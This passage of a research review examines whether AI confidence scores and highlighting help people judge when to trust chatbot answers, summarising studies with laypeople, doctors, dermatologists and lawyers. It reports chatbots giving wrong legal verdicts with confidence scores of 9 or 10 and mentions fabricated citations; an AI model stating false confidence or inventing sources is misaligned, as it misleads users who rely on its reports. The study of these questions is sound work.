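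The researchers then tested explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong. (This part was a simulation, which kept only the cases where the randomly assigned wording happened to match.)

However, their decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no way to find a better one, whereas the doctor with a doubtful blood test can consult the patient's record.

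A percentage can also mean different things to different people. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which some people took a confidence figure to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

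### Trust ratings

Many studies measure people's trust rather than their decisions. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot exchange about gardening, physics or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a maximum of 7,400 mg a day, about three times the correct maximum.

The researchers varied the confidence cue independently of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 with a low-confidence cue. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the cue changed ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small. The experiment shows that a cue can change beliefs, but not whether an accurate cue would prevent anyone from taking the wrong dose.

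*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 people in which colouring text by the model's confidence lowered trust, whether the confidence was high or low. Adding references raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones.

In Do, Ostrand and colleagues' *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), participants trusted answers more and found them easier to check when every phrase was colour-coded for factuality. Such ratings are not enough on their own, because more trust is an improvement only if the answer deserves it. In an experiment by Do and Geyer, who both also worked on that study, highlighting false claims did not help people judge statements correctly.

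### Clinicians and lawyers

Most of these participants were laypeople, and experiments on laypeople may overstate how easily wording sways doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, who used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool's written explanations made laypeople more likely to trust it whether it was right or wrong, but the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

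Some specialists have the opposite problem and rely on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists usually kept their own diagnosis. They switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their diagnosis 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. A warning flag would add little for such readers, who might benefit more from a reliable sign that the AI's answer is right.

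In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read medical histories alongside lists of possible diagnoses from an AI system. An intervention meant to adjust their trust in the AI did not make their diagnoses more accurate, and they overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%. They received no warning when they trusted it too much, so the result is weak evidence about whether a good confidence score would help. It does suggest that asking doctors to think about their trust is not enough.

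Some study designs cannot detect whether people rely on wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice. Annotated AI advice led to the most accurate diagnoses, but participants could have scored perfectly by accepting every suggestion.

Comparable experiments with lawyers are hard to find. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated documents labeled as written by a person or by an AI. Such labels don't help a lawyer decide which claims to check.

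### Systems in use

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested the public versions of three chatbots on 60 questions about Indian contract law, asking each for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 in 19 cases, Perplexity in nine and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in four. A lawyer who checked only answers with lower scores would have missed all of these errors.

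The prompt told each chatbot to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised its confidence. The researchers also requested the scores, which are not a feature of the products, so the audit covers what a user could get by asking.

The same researchers surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Seeing fabricated citations may make students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to notice them.

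*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* evaluates a tool that helps clinicians diagnose autism. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. The developers say they are adding certainty cues next to the suggested diagnoses, but clinicians in the study used a version without them.

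A numerical score may also fail to warn users when a product is used outside the conditions its makers tested. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, quotes an expert, Lange, who watched a model make recommendations for patients unlike any in its training and give them the same confidence score as a textbook case. This is one person's account rather than a measured error rate.

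The independent tests of legal research products described earlier did not measure whether lawyers could use a score or warning to spot wrong answers. A maker's technical document can show that a product flags or withholds doubtful claims. To find out whether this helps, someone would have to give lawyers or doctors the same questions with the feature on and off, then count the errors they accept and the correct advice they reject or never see.
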